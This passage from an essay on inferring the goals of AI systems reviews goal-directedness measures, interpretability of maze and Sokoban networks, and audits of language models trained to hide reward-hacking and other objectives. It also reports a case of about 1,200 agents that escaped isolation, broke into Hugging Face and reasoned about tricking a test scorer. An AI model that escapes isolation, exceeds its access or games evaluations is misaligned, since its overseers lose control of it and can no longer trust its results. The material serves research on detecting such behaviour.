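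MEG handles this well. If every policy earns the same average utility, the most random policy that earns it chooses every move at random. The set of models then contains only that policy, so the score is zero however we draw the diagram. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly add that all behaviors in the maze with no cheese are then equally goal-directed, but they all score zero, which is the right score when behavior provides no evidence about goals.

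Their example with two mice is harder. Both mice want the same piece of cheese, and each can watch the other. If one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To interpret its move, we need to know what it thinks the other mouse will do, which depends on what the other mouse thinks of it. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of systems that deal with people or with each other, although a quantity can be well defined even when it is too hard to compute.

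Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is that MEG starts from Dennett's approach, which allows several interpretations of a system to be equally good. They conclude that a system's MEG score can't be a property of the system alone, because it also depends on the goals, variables and model of the environment that the observer chose.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate objectives. This does not make the score subjective. Speed is also relative, since a train passenger is moving quickly relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, but two people who agree on the reference point will agree on the speed. Likewise, two observers who use the same policy, environment and utility function will calculate the same score. If the cheese hypothesis predicts the mouse's behavior better than guessing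 does, that is a fact about the mouse.

This reply works for comparing stated goals, but it is weaker when we want to know what a system is optimizing for, because nobody has given us a list of candidate goals. Adding narrower goals to the list can change which one scores highest, as the CliffWorld results show. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a high score doesn't reveal *the* goal of a system. They accept such measures as useful heuristics if people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

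To predict what an AI system will do in situations where we haven't observed it, we need a hypothesis about what its behavior has in common across situations. A goal is one of the most useful hypotheses of this kind, even if it isn't the only one that fits. Some people would prefer to watch what systems do in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. This would reveal dangerous behavior that occurs in the simulations, but no simulation covers every situation.

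### Willingness and ability in language models

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both what a language model wants and what it believes. With an animal such as a mouse, we can usually guess what it wants, such as food or safety, and work out its beliefs from its actions.

One way to make the problem easier is to give the model a goal and measure how hard it tries to achieve it. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not care much about cheese, and MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with the best it could do given its own abilities:

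goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

They tested this in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To find out how well a model could measure, they gave it a separate task of only estimating one block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size in the full task.

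For example, suppose there are four blocks. Two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers average only 15.9 cm, its score is (15.9 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly and couldn't average more than 15.9 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or to build the towers despite distractions and moves that sometimes went wrong. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now well behind the best models. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results couldn't rule out that they were fully goal-directed.

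The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. Context length didn't explain the drop in performance.

The ranking of the models was roughly the same across tasks, and it mostly agreed with a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to plan one, so it got a lower score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

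These results depend on a model trying its hardest on the small tasks. If it was also careless there, the researchers would have underestimated its abilities and overestimated its goal-directedness. A model might also be able to do each part but not realize how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

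A model with a low score may still have other goals. Developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that wanted to finish quickly would stop measuring early. The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

The same is true of the Functional Intentionality Test, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes. Chiappetta and Mahari proposed the test in 2026, basing it on how American courts and philosophers understand intent. One part scores whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it, and another scores how long it persists. A system could score highly on both while pursuing a goal that nobody had identified.

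Sometimes a model's mistakes suggest what else it might be optimizing for. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door but left the key. About 97% of the model's moves were still optimal, but three-quarters of the suboptimal moves were toward the key, which it picked up in 17% of runs. In another grid, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key.

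If we score the model only for reaching the goal square, we treat these detours as noise. Adding "collect keys" as a second goal would help us predict them. But reaching the square may still have been the model's only goal. Its instructions explained what keys and doors do, so it may have picked up the key in case it needed it, even though the whole grid was visible and had no door.

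## Evidence from inside the system

If we could trace what the language model computed as it went for the useless key, we might learn whether it was pursuing keys for their own sake or just as a precaution. This approach defines a system's goal as the objective it represents internally and uses to select its actions.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Block's conversation machine isn't one either, because it only looks up its replies.

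By this definition, the process that trains a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. The trained network may also be an optimizer, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call the objective it uses in its own search the mesa-objective. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and both would work equally well until it met a blue door. The behavioral objective, by contrast, is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's actions.

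Filan regards agency as a fact about how a system works, and objects to definitions that count something as an optimizer only if we can't usefully predict it mechanically. Under such definitions, a chess program would stop being an optimizer for anyone who could work out its moves from the source code. Dennett's reply about the Martians applies here too.

### Reading the corridor agent's program

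Suppose we can read the corridor agent's program and watch it choose a move in cell 2. Here is what we might find under each description:

| Description | What the program does in cell 2 |
|---|---|
| (a) Wants the coin | Locates the coin, works out that it would be 3 cells away after a move right and 5 after a move left, and picks the smaller number |
| (b) Wants to be as far right as possible | Compares the cell numbers 3 and 1 and picks the larger |
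| (c) Wants to be in cell 6 | Works out the same distances, 3 and 5, from a stored number 6, and picks the smaller |
| (d) Has a habit of moving right | Outputs "right" without comparing anything |
| (e) Wants to avoid the coin, picks the worst move | Same as (a) |

We could identify (d) because it makes no comparison and (b) because it has no particular destination. Programs (a) and (c) calculate the same two numbers, but we could tell them apart without moving the coin by checking where the 6 comes from. The agent is following the coin if its camera supplies the 6, and heading for the cell if the 6 is a constant.

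We can't tell (a) from (e) by reading the program, because we can still call the distances either costs or scores. Hubinger and colleagues' definition favors (a), because it counts whatever the search selects as scoring high. But the definition assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

A differently built agent might give us better evidence for (e). Suppose the program picks the larger distance and sends the command "left", but crossed wires make the motor go right. This agent approaches the coin wherever we put it, just like (a). If the program also predicts that the agent will arrive in cell 1, and registers an error when it arrives in cell 3, we have a good reason to think the agent is trying to avoid the coin and failing. Without that prediction, we could just as well count the wires as part of how the agent chooses. Armstrong has argued that access to a system's internal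 structure isn't enough, because labeling parts of it as its goals, its beliefs and its planner also requires normative assumptions.

### Finding a target and moving it

Neural networks are much harder to read than this program. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network from Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose at some point between the cheese and the top right corner, where the cheese had been during training.

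The network went to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, was right 82.4% of the time. The network's choice therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze, which suggests that it had two goals, each guiding its behavior under different conditions.

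About halfway through the network, its activations (internal values) form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese's position. They ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the network's moves mostly, but not entirely, by carrying the cheese's location.

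Next, the researchers raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a position they chose. The network often walked toward that position and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for positions far from the route to the top right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. It was even higher when they put real cheese on the square, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

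A network that avoided cheese would also need to represent the cheese's location, so finding the channels doesn't establish whether the network seeks cheese. The edits provide evidence that it does, because the network moved toward the false location. However, Mini and colleagues identified mechanisms only for the cheese goal. The network might represent the corner as a destination, or it might just tend to move up and to the right.

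Researchers have since looked for plans as well as targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on an 8-by-8 grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers hadn't given it an explicit model of the game to plan with.

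Bush and colleagues tested whether the network had already computed where it would push the boxes. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, if any. Another set predicted the network's own movements. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to do much planning itself, yet the probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly.

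The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. Editing the plans changed what the network did. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, which lets the network extend a route one step at a time. When a route reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

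These results are strong evidence that the network isn't acting from simple habit, but a plan may reveal little about the goal behind it. In the original corridor, agents that fit (a), (b) and (c) would all plan the same four moves. In Sokoban, a better clue to the goal is that the backward search starts from the target squares. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a function that scores outcomes. A starting point isn't obviously such a function, but it has a similar effect on which plans the network favors.

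### Searching for an objective that researchers planted

These methods are hard to check when nobody knows the system's true goal. To get around this, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three of the teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The exercise showed that an audit can succeed, but it tested only one model, and a team can't repeat it once they know the answer.

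Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, which could start afresh each time. They trained versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each version learned its behavior either from example conversations or from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Each was also trained not to confess, using one of two methods. Covering every combination took 56 models.

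The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers also gave it tools that read or changed the model's activations. The effect of these internal tools depended on the model's training:

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of internal tools on success |
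|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating answers that revealed nothing | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitating answers that revealed nothing | Change of less than 1 point |
| Documents | Also learning from examples of confessions to avoid | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also learning from examples of confessions to avoid | Down 3.8 points |

The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, without using any information from inside the system. The most effective of them raised the overall success rate to 58.0%.

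Internal evidence could still suggest what to ask about. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can interpret. Features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The same tool revealed features about competitive programming, but these indicated only the topic, and the investigator still didn't guess the behavior.

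An investigator can succeed in these audits without finding out whether the model represents any objective, because it only has to describe the planted behavior. A higher success rate wouldn't fix this limitation. One planted behavior, secretly wanting users to become emotionally attached, sounds like a goal, but another, becoming more and more peppy during a conversation, could easily be a habit. The researchers know what they trained each model to do, but as with the CoinRun agents, the model may have learned a different objective.

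### Reasons that models write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is partly internal evidence, because the model uses it to decide what to do next, but it is also behavior and can mislead us. The models in *AuditBench* learned not to confess, so their denials were weak evidence. Admissions could be unreliable too. When Sheshadri and colleagues changed models' activations to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator's success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

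Written reasoning was much more useful in a case from July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were taking a hacking test in which each agent had to retrieve a piece of data to prove it had succeeded.

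At least two motives fit the break-in. The agents might have wanted to steal answers, or to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Records of other agents' attempts would have been useful for either purpose, so looking at what the agents took wouldn't show which motive they had.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. When the classifier had to pick each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, also reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the most common reason was to learn how the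 scorer worked.

The agents' situation supports this conclusion. They had already worked out how to produce the right answer for any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method and fail them if it was not the intended one. Many were also confident that their task was impossible to complete as intended. An agent with those beliefs had little use for another copy of the answer and a strong reason to learn about the scorer. Hausman's circular problem is less severe here because the agents wrote down their beliefs as well as what they wanted.

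The percentages are uncertain, partly because METR's staff didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. They also thought the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might have wanted records of other attempts because of what they revealed about the scorer. Some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful. The classifier was also one of the models involved in the break-in, and METR couldn't rule out that it was misleading them.

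But the agents wrote openly about plans to deceive the scorer, so they don't seem to have been writing their reasoning to impress it. OpenAI also tries not to train on this reasoning, which gives models less incentive to make it look good. This evidence and the agents' beliefs about their tasks make interest in the scorer the better explanation, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

The agents may have wanted the information for more than their own passing scores. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't usually do. Some of these agents believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have had little to lose, but their reasoning also expressed a wish to help the group.

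One experiment that could help is to tell a fresh copy of an agent that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agent is optimizing only for its own passing score, it should then submit the answer it has and stop. METR couldn't run this kind of experiment on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

### Doubts about looking for goals inside

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a system may pursue a goal without representing it. They cite research on mice whose brains seem to track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. They also mention bacteria and flatworms, whose goal-directed behavior biologists have explained without appealing to intentions or representations.

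Hubinger and colleagues don't think every trained network is an optimizer, so they can accept that the rule correctly returns no goal when a system has no internal objective. But relying on this answer could be dangerous. A network made of many separate habits might steer toward the same harmful outcome from almost any starting point, and calling it goalless wouldn't help us predict that. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether internal search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective.

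A related difficulty is that different mechanisms can implement the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

That conclusion is too strong. We could usually find out which task a network had learned by testing it on examples from both. The weights determine its answers, so they must contain the information, even though the probes couldn't extract it. The experiment is better evidence against a goal detector that works on any network. The *AuditBench* results also support this, because internal tools that helped with models trained on documents didn't help with models that had learned the same behaviors from conversations. Mini and colleagues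 avoided this problem by studying one network closely and checking what happened when they changed it.

A probe's results can also reflect its makers' idea of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2024 study in which Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as the sign of goal-directedness. In the corridor, a reward only for reaching cell 6 is sparse, while its shaped version gives a reward or penalty for nearly every move. A perfectly rational agent would behave the same way under both. If a probe classified an agent trained on one as more goal-directed than an agent trained on the other, it would be detecting a difference in how they had learned rather than in what they were trying to do.

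Probes for more concrete facts, such as where a network will push a box, are less vulnerable to this objection because we can check their results against what happens next. But inferring a goal from those facts requires a further argument, and people may disagree about that argument.

Even a clear representation needs interpreting. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think it is still searching for cheese, because a goal depends partly on the world outside the system. Similarly, the channels that Mini and colleagues found track the cheese's location in the maze, but they might be responding to its color. We could test this by putting a yellow block in the maze. If the channels respond to the block and the network heads for it, then "wants yellow things" is the better guide to where the network will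 go next, even though its training rewarded it only for reaching cheese.
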